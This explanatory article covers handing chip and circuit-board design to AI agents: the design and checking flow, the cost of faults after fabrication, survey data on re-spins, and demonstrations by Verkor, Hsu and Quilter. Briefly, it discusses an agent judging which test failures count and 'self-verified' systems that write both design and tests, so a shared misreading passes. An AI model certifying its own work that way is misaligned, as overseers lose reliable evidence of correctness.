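# Delegating electronic hardware design to AI: faults, checking and the acceptance of work

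## How electronic hardware is designed, checked and built

Electronic hardware design turns a description of what a device should do into files from which a factory can build it. The device may be a chip (an integrated circuit, with transistors and wires on a piece of silicon) or a printed circuit board (PCB), which holds chips and other parts and joins them with copper tracks. Engineers do nearly all of this work in electronic design automation (EDA) software, which has automated more and more of the drawing and checking over the decades. The newest addition is the agent, an AI system built on a language model that plans, runs tools, reads the results and revises its work over many steps. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026), the three companies that dominate chip design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, now all offer one.

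Agents first proved useful in writing software, where a company can often fix a mistake after release by sending out a patch. In hardware, a fault is a design mistake that makes the built product fail to meet its specification or its users' needs. The fault is in every board or chip made from that design, and the usual remedy is a re-spin, which is another round of fabrication. This raises the question of how much design work people can hand to an agent, and under what supervision. Supervision here means everything people do to direct, check and approve an agent's work, from step-by-step review to one final approval.

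### A board, from specification to bring-up

A small sensor board might have a microcontroller, a voltage regulator and a connector. Its design begins with a specification of the supply voltage, the size, what the board must measure and how it must send out the readings. From that, engineers draw up a bill of materials (the list of parts) and a schematic (a diagram of how the pins of those parts connect). Each electrical connection between pins is a net, and the complete set of nets is the netlist. At this stage, the design does not specify where the parts and connections go on the board.

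Whether a connection is right depends mostly on the datasheet, the manufacturer's document that gives each pin's function and limits. *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), which describes a commercial agent for reviewing schematics, gives the example of a 3.3-volt signal driving a 1.8-volt input, which can damage the part or make it malfunction silently. An electrical rule check (ERC) finds structural mistakes such as unconnected pins and shorted nets. Circuit simulation calculates how the circuit would behave, using part models and test inputs that an engineer supplies.

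The next step is the layout, the geometry that the factory manufactures. Placement sets each part's position and orientation. Routing draws the copper tracks, with vias where a track has to pass from one copper layer to another. *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that routing is difficult because nets compete for space, so a track that is good by itself may block a connection not yet made. Some nets also have their own requirements. For instance, the two tracks of a differential pair carry one signal between them and have to run side by side.

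The layout then goes through two automatic tests. The design-rule check (DRC) tests whether it obeys the manufacturer's geometric rules, such as minimum track width and the clearance between tracks. The layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) tests whether it contains the circuit that the schematic describes. Finally, most companies hold a design review, in which a colleague compares the schematic with the datasheets connection by connection. The review is slow because a moderately complex board has hundreds of parts, by Dumont and colleagues' estimate, and a single datasheet can exceed 100 pages.

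Then the company sends the files to the manufacturer. Correcting the design after this point requires a new manufacturing run and causes weeks to months of delay, whereas an earlier correction takes engineers' time and some repeated checks.

Testing continues after the board is ordered. The manufacturer may run a flying-probe test, in which moving needles check the connections on the bare board. Once the assembler has soldered the parts, cameras and X-ray machines inspect the result. In bring-up, engineers install the board, load its firmware and check whether it meets the specification. Srinivasan, Turnbull and Pearce (2026), in *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test*, note that a flaw missed at one stage carries into the next and can raise costs there, and that repair usually requires rebuilding the board. A wrong pin found at bring-up could have been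 moved in the schematic in a minute.

### A chip, from specification to tape-out

The specification for a chip such as a small processor lists the instructions it must execute and sets targets for speed, power and area. Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in Verilog or a related language, to describe what the digital circuit does in each clock cycle.

Functional verification checks whether the RTL does what the specification requires. The main tool is the testbench, code that feeds inputs to a simulated design and compares its outputs with the expected ones. For a processor, the expected outputs can come from a reference simulator running the same program. Formal verification instead uses mathematical proof to show that the design has a stated property for all allowed inputs. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), a report from the company Verkor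 on its chip-design agent, cites a common estimate that verification takes over half of total spending.

Synthesis turns the RTL into a netlist of logic gates. Place and route then turns the netlist into a layout. A floorplan assigns areas to the large blocks, placement positions the gates, clock-tree synthesis builds the wiring that delivers the clock signal, and routing connects the rest.

Sign-off is the final set of checks and approvals before fabrication. Silicon Sprint AUC's *Module 4*, a training module, puts the electrical checks first. Parasitic extraction calculates the resistance and capacitance of the wires as drawn. Static timing analysis uses those figures to check that signals on every path arrive neither too early nor too late. An IR-drop report shows how much voltage the power wiring loses on the way to the gates. Engineers fix any remaining violations with an engineering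 change order, a limited edit to the nearly finished design. They run DRC and LVS only after these repairs, which change the geometry those two checks examine. In the open-source tool chain, the layout program does not run full DRC and LVS, and ocdcpro's *OpenROAD*, a guide to that program, directs users to separate tools.

Tape-out is the release of the finished layout for manufacture, traditionally as a GDSII file. The manufacturer uses the layout to make the mask set, the patterned plates from which the chip is printed, and any later change means replacing some or all of the masks. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), Verkor's second report, estimates that a set costs more than $30 million at the most advanced processes. Changes become expensive some time before tape-out. Verkor's first report calls a last-minute RTL change, to meet a speed target or fix a rare bug,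 the most expensive and painful part of the process, because it undoes finished work and may introduce new bugs.

Engineers can also load RTL into an FPGA, a chip whose logic they can reconfigure after manufacture, instead of using it to make masks. A fault in the RTL may then be no harder to correct than one in software. The question of supervision is most pressing when the logic cannot be changed after manufacture.

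### How an agent runs the design tools

Engineers have long left parts of this work to algorithms. Chip synthesis and placement have relied on mathematical optimisation since the 1980s. On circuit boards, autorouters search for a path for each net under the geometric rules, although complex boards still need tuning and manual repair. Synopsys added reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) to its chip tools in 2020. The goal of removing people from the process also predates current AI agents. The documentation of OpenROAD, an open-source chip layout project, describes a research programme that aimed to complete layouts within 24 hours with no human in the loop.

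Newer layout software does not always use a language model either. Quilter reports in *Project Speedrun* that its "physics-driven AI" laid out a two-board computer, which one engineer then cleaned up in 38.5 hours, against 428 hours quoted for manual layout. The figures are Quilter's own. The clean-up shows how much work may remain after a layout tool has finished.

Each of these tools solves a problem that an engineer has defined. An autorouter searches for paths between pads but cannot move the pads. An optimiser adjusts a given list of settings to improve a given score. When the result is bad, the software reports failure and stops. LibreLane, a scripted chip flow, raises an error by default if its checkers count any violations, according to its manual, *Built-in Steps and their Configuration Variables*. Someone then has to read the log and decide whether to move a block, loosen a constraint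 or rewrite the RTL. An agent takes over both tasks. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction, between solvers that improve one measure and agents that coordinate the whole set of tools.

Chip design tools accept scripts, commonly in Tcl, and can run unattended in batch mode, so an agent needs little more than a command line, a text editor and a way to hand subtasks to other copies of the model. Hsu (2026) used Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, on a single workstation to go from a written specification to a 1.55 GHz chip layout in 2 hours and 34 minutes. Circuit boards are a little harder for agents to work with because schematic software often stores designs in proprietary formats, but boards can also be described in text. Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* describes a project in which Claude writes reference designs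 for boards in a language called Zener.

Verkor's first report describes the loop in the most detail. The agent received a 219-word requirements document for a processor, along with manuals, a compiler and Spike, a reference simulator. It wrote and reviewed a design proposal, then wrote each module and a testbench for it. Next it ran test programs on the simulated processor and compared every register write with Spike's. In one run, the third write went to the wrong register. The agent converted the recorded signals to a table, searched it with a Python script it wrote, and traced the fault to an instruction that the processor had fetched after a jump and failed to discard. It then read timing reports and revised the RTL to shorten the slowest paths. After 12 hours it had a layout that ran at 1.48 GHz according to the tools' analysis, below the required 1.6 GHz.

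The tools' reports helped correct the agent's reasoning. Krishna and colleagues recount that the agent at one point reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter path in silicon, which the timing report showed to be false. An engineer with the same misconception would have learned from the same report, though more slowly.

Zhang and colleagues built an agent for routing circuit boards on top of a conventional router. A simple procedure first breaks each net into connections, puts the shortest nets first and gives every connection a corridor across the board. The router in KiCad, a widely used open-source board tool, then tries to draw the tracks. When a connection fails repeatedly, the agent's language model receives images of the board and a record of what was tried, where the track got stuck and what may have blocked it. The model then revises the plan, for example by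 changing the corridor, order or layer, and leaves the accepted tracks alone.

On one set of real boards, this agent produced a fully connected layout within the design rules every time. The autorouter Freerouting did so 64% of the time, and an earlier agent built on GPT-5.4 never did. On a harder set, the new agent succeeded 40% of the time and Freerouting 30%. Whether an agent does better than an autorouter therefore depends a good deal on how its designers divide the work between the model and the older software.

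According to Tom's Hardware, commercial agents follow the same pattern. The model generates a proposal, and an established engine that always gives the same result for the same input checks it. The loop is fastest on RTL, where a simulation gives a quick pass or fail. In physical layout, a single tool run can take days, so an agent gets far fewer attempts.

*ChipOmni* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop among four agents. One plans and acts, another runs the checks, a third diagnoses failures and writes repair tickets, and the last condenses the history to keep the model's working context manageable. The system took a written processor specification to the layout of a small system-on-chip that passed physical sign-off, with no human intervention after the start. The checking agent also derives the acceptance criteria for each stage from the specification, so although the DRC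 rules still come from the manufacturer, a language model produces both the design and part of the standard used to judge it.

### What "supervision" can mean

People who disagree about supervising agents are sometimes talking about different activities. One is directing the steps, or deciding what to do next. Nobody did this for Verkor's processor once the run had begun, but the requirements document gave some direction in advance. It limited the average number of clock cycles per instruction, and Krishna and colleagues found that without this limit the agent sometimes produced a markedly slower design. The autonomy levels that vendors and researchers quote mostly describe who directs the steps. Zang and colleagues, for example, distinguish a level at which AI drives tasks while a human monitors from one at which the human only defines the intent.

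Checking the result is a separate job, and people, conventional tools or other agents can do it. *From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) describes a student competition in which teams prompted language models to write the RTL for a processor extension. The organisers accepted simulation, synthesis, timing and layout reports as evidence that a design was correct, but never a model's output. Teams had to pass a graded gate at the end of each of four phases to continue, and 22 of the 108 finished. The agent that Dumont and colleagues describe does the checking itself. When an engineer submits a board for review, it fetches the datasheets, compares them with the schematic pin by pin and posts comments for the engineer.

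Somebody must then authorise the fabrication order and take responsibility if the product fails. A clean DRC report can inform that decision, but the person who approves the order remains responsible for it. "The crucial approval checkpoints are still going to be human-driven," Anand Thiruvengadam of Synopsys told Tom's Hardware. A company could keep a human in charge of approval and still let an agent direct every earlier step. It would then have to decide how much the approver must personally examine. This is already a practical problem, as Verkor describes human review in its second report as the major bottleneck in working with its agent.

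There are three main positions on when to accept an agent's work. The first is that passing the automatic checks is sufficient for release. The second is that engineers should still approve the work at fixed points, whatever the results of the checks. The third and most demanding is that the work should be accepted only under the rules for tool qualification, which require documented evidence that people can rely on a tool for a stated use in safety-related development.

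## What a fault costs after fabrication

How strictly a company should judge an agent's work depends partly on what it loses by accepting a faulty design. The company must pay to fabricate corrected boards or chips, and it must cover wages and other running costs while the project runs late. It also loses the profit that a working product would have earned in the meantime. Once customers have the faulty product, the company faces liabilities too, including repairs, refunds, compensation and penalties. People quote the fabrication cost most often because it is the easiest to price, but it is rarely the largest.

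### From a prototype board to a leading-edge chip

A fault costs least when an engineer finds it on a prototype board at bring-up, because nobody outside the company has the product yet and the company pays only for fabrication and some weeks of engineers' time. Mail-order manufacturers sell a handful of small two-layer boards for less than a hundred dollars, and an engineer can sometimes cut a track and solder on a wire to keep testing until the new boards arrive. A dense board with many copper layers and hundreds of parts costs far more. Dumont and colleagues put a board re-spin at tens of thousands of dollars, but they give no source, and their company sells a tool for preventing re-spins. The figure is plausible for a complex board but much too high for a small sensor board.

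The same re-spin costs more late in a product's schedule, even though the factory charges the same. As an illustration, suppose a company expects a new product to earn a profit of $200,000 a month, and a fault delays the launch by two months. The new boards might cost $30,000, while the missed profit could reach $400,000. If customers are willing to wait, the company recovers much of that profit later. If the product had to be in shops by December, or a competitor launches first, it recovers very little. Lost sales therefore make up most of the cost of a late re-spin, although they are the hardest part to estimate.

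For chips, the masks add a large fixed cost. Commonly quoted prices for a full mask set range from roughly $100,000 for a 180-nanometre process to a million dollars or more at 28 nanometres. The 180-nanometre process dates from around 2000 and is still used for sensors and power chips. These figures are rough because factories rarely publish their prices. Small teams can avoid most of the expense by sharing a mask set with other designs on a multi-project wafer. But these shared runs start on fixed dates, so a team that finds a fault may lose months waiting for the next one, even if it spends fairly little.

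Krishna and colleagues estimate that a mask set for N2, TSMC's 2-nanometre process, costs more than $30 million, and that the whole design process costs over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. Verkor wants its agent to replace much of that spending and cites no source for either number, so both are best read as orders of magnitude. On these figures, new masks would be only part of the loss. Spread over 18 to 36 months, $400 million is about $11 million to $22 million a month, so keeping the full team on for roughly six weeks to three months would cost as much as the masks. A re-spin does not need the full team, but it can easily last longer, because a factory takes several months to process leading-edge wafers and bring-up then starts again.

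Lost sales add to the cost of a fault. Kumar (2026), in *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection*, quotes Navin Bishnoi of the chip company Marvell as saying that failing to get a chip right the first time costs "hundreds of millions of dollars of delay". Bishnoi was arguing for AI in verification and did not break down the figure. If he is roughly right, delay and lost sales together cost about ten times as much as the masks.

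Some re-spins are much milder than this. A fault in the wiring may need new masks only for the metal layers, and designers often scatter spare gates across a chip to make such repairs possible. Some large chipmakers also plan for as many as four re-spins, according to Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. A scheduled re-spin still requires new masks and wafers but causes little unexpected delay.

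### Three faults that reached customers

When a fault is found after a product goes on sale, the company has to deal with every unit it has shipped. The best-known example in chips is the division fault in Intel's Pentium processor. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, came across it in 1994 while summing the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two).

The Pentium divided by a version of long division in base 4. At each step it chose a digit of the answer, multiplied the divisor by that digit, and subtracted the product from the remainder. If r is the remainder, d the divisor and q the chosen digit, the rule is:

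new r = 4r − qd, where q is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2

Because negative digits are available, a later step can correct a choice that was slightly too high. The circuit could therefore choose each digit from a lookup table, using only the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor. But later digits can contribute at most 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 and so on, which adds up to 2/3, so the remainder must never exceed two-thirds of the divisor.

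Five cells at the edge of the table held a 0 where they should have held a 2. In those cells, 4r is close to 8/3 of the divisor. Subtracting twice the divisor would have reduced it to about 2/3 of the divisor, just within the limit. The faulty chip subtracted nothing, which left a remainder about four times too large, and no choice of later digits could correct the answer. The chip gave 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, when the correct result is 1.33382.

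Intel's white paper of November 1994 attributed the missing table entries to an error in a script that transferred the table into the chip's design. Ken Shirriff examined the table in photographs of the silicon in 2024 and counted 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. He thought a mathematical mistake about the table's boundary was a more likely cause. Under either explanation, the fault was in the logic design and verification missed it.

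Intel calculated that the fault would affect about one in nine billion random divisions, and that a typical spreadsheet user would meet an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which had a competing processor, made different assumptions about which numbers people divide and how often, and calculated one error every 24 days. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed them. After weeks of public anger, it offered one to any owner who asked, and it took a charge of $475 million for replacements and unsaleable stock. Nearly all of this was the cost of having sold the faulty chip, and very little was for redesign and new masks, because a corrected version was already on the way.

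In 2011 Intel recalled a chipset because of a fault that no test of its logic would have shown. The chipset, code-named Cougar Point, connected Intel's new processors to disks and other devices. On 31 January, about three weeks after the first computers went on sale, Intel announced that some of the disk ports could degrade over time. Intel told the technology site AnandTech that a transistor in the clock circuit for four of the six ports received too high a voltage for its thin insulating layer. The transistor leaked more current as it aged, and a port could eventually stop working. The ports worked as specified when they were new. During circuit design, someone chose the wrong transistor for the voltage, and the reliability tests before release did not reveal the mistake.

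Intel could correct the chip by changing a metal layer. It estimated the cost of repairing and replacing the affected parts and systems at $700 million. It also expected to lose about $300 million of revenue that quarter but did not expect a material effect on full-year revenue, which implies that most of the sales would only be delayed. The new masks probably cost well under 1% of the repair bill. A re-spin of the same chip a few months earlier would have been a routine expense.

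Some batteries in Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone, released in August 2016, overheated and caught fire. Samsung recalled the phones and sent out replacements with batteries from another supplier, but some of those caught fire as well. Samsung then withdrew the product. By October, when the US Consumer Product Safety Commission extended the recall to 1.9 million phones, Samsung had received 96 reports of overheating in the United States, or about one for every 20,000 phones. These included 13 reports of burns and 47 of property damage.

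Samsung published its findings in January 2017, after tests on more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. The original battery's fault was mainly in the design of the cell, whose pouch left too little room at one corner and bent the negative electrode. The replacement had a manufacturing fault, in which sharp ridges left by welding could pierce the layer that separates the electrodes. Some of those cells also lacked insulating tape. DRC and LVS could not have caught either fault, because they do not examine the inside of a battery. The second recall also shows the danger of a hurried correction, since Samsung had switched to the new battery before it understood how that battery could fail.

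Samsung cut its estimate of operating profit for one quarter by 2.6 trillion won (about $2.3 billion at the time) because of the recall. It then warned that it would miss out on roughly 3.5 trillion won more over the next two quarters because it had no phone to sell. Lost sales therefore cost more than the recall itself. Compensation for the people who were burned would be small compared with either sum. When a product injures someone, the company's losses are a poor measure of the harm, whoever is legally liable. For example, a faulty medical device could kill a patient, yet its recall could cost far less than Samsung's because only a few hundred units were sold.

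### How often human-led projects fail first time

Engineers find most faults in the first chips or boards back from the factory, and the company pays for a re-spin without publicizing the problem. The closest thing to a public record of these faults is a long-running survey by Siemens EDA and the market-research firm Wilson Research Group. Of the 604 participants in Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 320 worked on IC/ASIC projects, meaning chips whose logic is fixed at manufacture, and 284 worked on FPGA projects.

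The result that attracted the most attention was the rate of first-silicon success, meaning that a chip can go into production from its first fabrication, without a re-spin. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), in which Harry Foster announces the results of his survey for Siemens, reports that only 5% of IC/ASIC participants had achieved it, compared with 14.4% in 2024. If all 320 answered the question, 5% is about 16 people. The figure had been falling for some time. *Part 12*, a Siemens post on the 2022 survey, gives 24% for that year and about 30% as the usual level over the previous two decades.

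Functional verification took about half of the time on these projects, with Siemens reporting averages of 49% for chips and 51% for FPGAs in 2026. Two-thirds of chip projects were also late in 2022, and according to Semiconductor Engineering the share had risen to 75% by the 2024 survey.

Logic or functional flaws were the most common cause of re-spins in the 2022 survey, followed by analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield (the share of manufactured chips that work), according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. Analogue faults also affected small chips and older processes. Siemens found that nearly half of designs with fewer than a million gates had needed a re-spin because of them, and that processes of 7 nanometres or below accounted for only about 16% of the cases.

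Participants in Foster's survey named design errors most often as the cause of functional flaws, and they also often blamed specifications that were changing, incorrect or incomplete. An agent that follows a wrong specification perfectly still produces a faulty chip. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that by 2024, errors related to yield, reliability, safety and security were rising while logic errors were stable or falling. Participants in the 2026 survey also named firmware, power, clocking and timing as contributors. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) adds that a chip can fail even though each block is correct and every planned test passes, because the parts interact under real workloads in ways nobody had written down.

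The FPGA figures concern escapes, faults that pass every check before fabrication or release. In 2026, 98% of the FPGA participants who answered reported at least one non-trivial bug that escaped into production. The share in 2024 was 87%, according to Siemens' *2024 Wilson Research Group FPGA functional verification trend report*. Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* reports that 60% of projects in 2024 had two or more. Escapes are in one way worse than re-spins, since the faulty design is already in use. But engineers can often reload an FPGA in the field, so a team may sensibly release a design with less checking than it would give a chip.

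#### How far to trust the survey

The long decline is less certain than the headline figures suggest, because Siemens changed how it recruits survey participants. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that from 2007 to 2022 the company recruited from industry lists, including members of its own training site, Verification Academy. From 2024 it used a firm that supplies survey participants, and screened them for relevant experience. Siemens warns against treating the results before and after the change as measurements of the same population. The fall from 24% to 14% spans that change, so some of it may come from surveying different people.

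Siemens' accounts of its 2024 survey are also hard to reconcile. The *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* on that survey describes a random sample from several purchased industry lists and does not mention a sample provider. Siemens' later account may be more careful, since its purpose was to explain the method.

If the method was the same in both years, the fall from 14.4% to 5% is easier to defend, because it is too large to be sampling error in groups of this size. However, unusually many participants skipped some questions in 2024, and many of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. The survey also counts participants' reports, so two colleagues on the same failed chip could appear as two failures. It also counts a chip as missing first-silicon success even if the company had always planned to fabricate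 it twice.

Siemens also has an interest in the answer, because a worsening record gives customers a reason to buy more of its verification software. It wrote the 2024 questions and analysed the answers, while Wilson Research Group carried out the survey. However, Siemens excluded its account team's customer list that year to reduce bias. Foster is also cautious about the new figures, writing that the study does not establish that any individual factor, including processor content, AI acceleration, safety or security, causes the decline.

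Others have offered explanations, several of them plausible. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough staff. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* points to car makers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. Brian Bailey, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, blames pressure from the AI boom, which pushes teams to deliver more with the same tools. In a comment below the article, he concedes that the survey identifies no cause and that cost-cutting might also have contributed.

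AI tools could have affected the 2026 figures. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of participants used AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects, although only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across verification. The question defined AI broadly enough to include older optimisation methods. The survey therefore covers projects that people led, often with some help from AI, and it cannot show whether that help raised or lowered the failure rate.

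#### What agents should have to match

Despite these doubts about how bad the human record is and whether it is getting worse, its general level is fairly clear. Even at the historical 30% success rate, seven in ten chip projects needed a re-spin. A company that refused an agent's design because it might contain a fault would, by the same standard, have to refuse nearly every design from its own engineers. The useful comparison is whether an agent's designs need more re-spins, or have more serious faults that escape detection, than the designs people would have produced for the same product with the same checking budget.

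That comparison has to be between similar designs. The 5% comes mostly from large chips with processors and software. An agent may get a small, well-specified block right far more often, but an engineer given the same block might do just as well. Many of the agents' published results also don't include a fabricated chip. For example, Krishna and colleagues had their agent lay out an encryption core in ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory manufactures, so there is no first-silicon result to count even if the layout meets every target in the design tools.

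The re-spin rate also misses the most expensive faults. The Pentium, the 2011 chipset and the Note 7 had all shipped before their faults were found, so a re-spin alone was not enough. Those faults were either very rare or slow to appear. An agent could match engineers on first-silicon success and still let through more such faults, and it might take years of sales before anyone noticed. A company can test a prototype board by building it and accept the occasional re-spin. Before releasing a product that could burn someone, though, it would need evidence about how many faults get past testing, and a good record on prototypes provides very little of that.

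## The case for letting agents work until the automatic checks pass

Companies already depend on automatic checks to catch their engineers' mistakes. Few chip companies would order masks without simulation, timing analysis, DRC and LVS, however much they trusted the people who drew the layout. Those who would give agents the most freedom argue that the same checks can catch an agent's mistakes. In their view, an agent's frequent mistakes matter little as long as trusted tools reject its bad designs and it can try again.

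### Why an unreliable designer might be good enough

The argument relies on designs usually being much harder to produce than to check. An engineer may need weeks to connect several thousand pins on a crowded board, but a computer can measure the gaps between the finished tracks in minutes, and it gets the same answer whoever drew them. Designing a processor is also hard, but anyone with a reference simulator can run the same program on the design and the simulator and compare the results.

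Mirfasihi and colleagues explain the results of their student competition by saying that the tools determined whether each revision was acceptable. They do not claim that a language model "autonomously designed a correct chip".

Other developers want one system to both produce the design and check it. Stelios Diamantidis of Cognichip, a start-up that trains AI models for chip design, calls its product "self-verified" in the Tom's Hardware article *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*. This is a weaker safeguard, because a model that misreads the specification may write the same mistake into the design and the tests, and the design will then pass. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), which advises analogue designers on using agents, warns them not to accept an agent's "pass" without checking it. The case for letting agents work until the checks pass is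 stronger when someone else supplies the checks, as a factory does with its design rules.

How much the agent's reliability matters depends on how many faulty designs get past the checks. Let p be the share of the agent's proposals that are correct, and e the share of faulty proposals that pass anyway. If every correct proposal passes, then:

faulty share of accepted designs = (1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e)

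If the checks catch every fault, no accepted design is faulty, however bad the agent is. Its mistakes only waste computer time. But if the checks pass one in every thousand faulty designs, the agent's reliability matters. When half of its proposals are correct, about 0.1% of the accepted designs are faulty. When only one proposal in a hundred is correct, about 9% are. So a very unreliable agent needs much better checks than a fairly reliable one.

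The formula treats each proposal as a fresh attempt, whereas most agents repair the design that failed. They remove the faults the checks report and may leave the ones the checks cannot detect. Supporters can reply that engineers work the same way and check their designs with the same tools. That reply is fair if agents are about as reliable as engineers before checking, but if they are much less reliable, the same checks will let through more faults.

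Supporters also claim that agents can try far more designs than people can. Verkor's processor is an example. When a processor takes a branch in a program, it may lose one or more clock cycles while it fetches the right instruction. Losing only one cycle requires an earlier comparison, which adds logic to one of the slowest paths and may force the whole chip to run at a lower clock rate. Krishna and colleagues report that their agent wrote versions with one-cycle and two-cycle penalties, took both to layout, and concluded that the one-cycle version could meet the target clock rate. A human team would usually have to choose from experience and estimates, because a second layout would take too long.

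Having an agent generate many variants and choosing the best helps with speed, power and area, which the tools measure directly. It helps much less with correctness, because a hundred variants that pass the same incomplete test may all contain the same fault, and choosing the fastest won't remove it.

### A processor in 12 hours and an accelerator in 80

Verkor's first demonstration was the 12-hour run that started from a 219-word requirements document. The agent checked the processor against the Spike simulator using programs that included MD5 (a standard calculation that turns a file into a short fingerprint) and CoreMark (a benchmark for small processors). The best version of the processor scored 3,261 on CoreMark, which Krishna and colleagues considered roughly equal to an Intel Celeron laptop processor from 2011. People wrote the requirements, supplied the tools and decided to stop the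 run before the clock rate reached its target.

The processor existed only in simulation. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reported that Verkor had not fabricated it and planned to show a version on an FPGA in July 2026. The layout was for the academic ASAP7 process, so a company that wanted the chip would have to redo the layout for a real manufacturing process. Verkor's title calls the processor "Linux-capable", but the requirements document lists no interrupt input, which Linux ordinarily needs. The agent could therefore meet every requirement in that document without producing a processor that runs Linux.

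Someone outside Verkor has obtained a similar result. *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* (Hsu, 2026) reports four runs with a publicly available Claude model, at a total cost of $9.80 in tokens. Two of them produced layouts, at a modest 100 MHz, for SkyWater's 130-nanometre process, which a factory does use to make chips. In every run, the design passed all 40 tests in a standard set for RISC-V, the open instruction set that both projects used, and passed them again after layout. These results still come from design tools, but they make it unlikely that Verkor's processor depended on anything secret.

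A common objection is that the models may have been trained on the many open-source RISC-V processors available online. Krishna and colleagues call this "a specious point". A copied design that passes good checks works as well as an original one, so the objection matters little for the processor itself, but it matters more for predicting how the agent will do on a chip that has no public equivalent.

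Verkor's second demonstration is a better test of that. In May 2026, Krishna and colleagues reported that a new version of the agent had designed an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data that a language model keeps in memory while it generates text. They knew of no existing hardware for TurboQuant. The agent received about a page of instructions, the TurboQuant references and an existing software version. Over 80 hours it chose an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and produced a layout for a large FPGA. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units and meets the requested clock rate of 125 MHz. It uses the FlashAttention method and floating-point arithmetic, which are both well known, but the agent could not have copied the whole design from a public source.

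The checking was also harder because the accelerator used 16-bit numbers where it could, to save space, so its results differed slightly from those of the reference software. Any difference could have been harmless rounding or a sign of a fault. The agent traced each one to its cause and attributed most of them to reasonable trade-offs between accuracy and cost. It found one real fault, in a unit that calculates exponentials, and replaced the formula. This weakens the case for relying on automatic checks, because a check is no longer automatic if the agent decides which failures count. People could avoid this problem by setting a maximum error before the run begins.

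The amount of testing was limited too. Because there were too few simulation servers, the agent could run the full language model with a context of only 64 tokens (the short pieces of text that such models process). Krishna and colleagues mention that more computing power might allow 32,000. A test with 64 tokens could easily miss faults that appear only when a long context fills the memory.

The encryption core in the same report fits the argument much better. It implements the AES standard, and the agent compared it with a trusted software library on the published test cases and about 100,000 random inputs. AES has one correct output for each combination of key and data. The core contains 160 copies of a circuit that replaces one byte with another. If any copy gave the wrong answer for a single byte value, about one random input in 256 would trigger the error, so 100,000 inputs would almost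 certainly reveal it.

That reasoning does not apply to every small circuit. The agent tested a 32-bit floating-point adder on 918,000 of about 18 quintillion possible input pairs. If all the tests had been random, they would have had only about a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a fault as rare as the Pentium's. The agent included special cases that often cause trouble, which improves the odds by an unknown amount.

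Most of the weaknesses that Krishna and colleagues admit in their two reports waste time without letting faults through. The first version of their agent tried to lengthen the processor's pipeline when a simpler change might have met the timing target. The second sometimes rewrote RTL when a small change to a script would have done, and could take 20 minutes to answer an easy question. A patient company can tolerate these delays. But the second version also set some goals too aggressively, such as the clock rate, and no automatic check can detect that a company has asked for the wrong chip. In their first report, Krishna and colleagues wrote that experienced architects would remain critical for guiding such systems, but by the second they were more confident in the agent's judgement.

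### A computer that booted first time

Project Speedrun went further than Verkor's demonstrations in that Quilter had the design built. The two-board computer has 843 components and 5,141 pins, according to Quilter's *Design Files*. Quilter's software uses reinforcement learning and no language model, but it is a good example of proposing and checking. It runs many layouts in parallel under different constraints, tests them, and offers an engineer the ones a factory could make.

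I-Connect007's *Quilter Unveils World’s First Computer Designed by AI* reports that Quilter's software completed 98% of the placement, routing and physical checking in 27 hours. One engineer then spent 12 hours cleaning up the baseboard and 26.5 hours on the smaller board that carries the processor.

Both boards worked on the first attempt. Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the memory ran at full speed and Linux started without warnings. The computer then handled a camera, a video output and network traffic at the same time without a reset. Several units behaved alike, so the result did not depend on one unusually good board. The memory result is the most impressive, because memory tracks carry very fast signals and poor routing often stops the memory from working at all.

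Quilter estimates that only about 10% of first board revisions work correctly, VentureBeat reports, but a team that copies a proven schematic should succeed much more often. Speedrun's success was therefore less surprising than the estimate suggests. Quilter was recreating a computer around a widely used NXP processor, and its engineers first tested the new baseboard with the processor module from NXP's evaluation kit. The boards evidently followed NXP's design closely enough for the parts to be interchangeable. The software also started from a finished schematic, so a wrong pin, an unsuitable regulator or a missing component would have been the engineers' mistake. Speedrun did not test whether AI can avoid such mistakes.

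The clean-up is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to release designs as soon as they pass. Quilter describes the software's output as a complete layout that had already gone through DRC, but the company still paid an engineer to work on it for almost a full working week. Only the cleaned-up layout went to the factory, so the boot is little evidence of whether the original output would have worked. The engineer may have corrected serious faults or mostly tidied the layout. Quilter has published the files from before and after the clean-up, so an outside engineer could compare them to find out.

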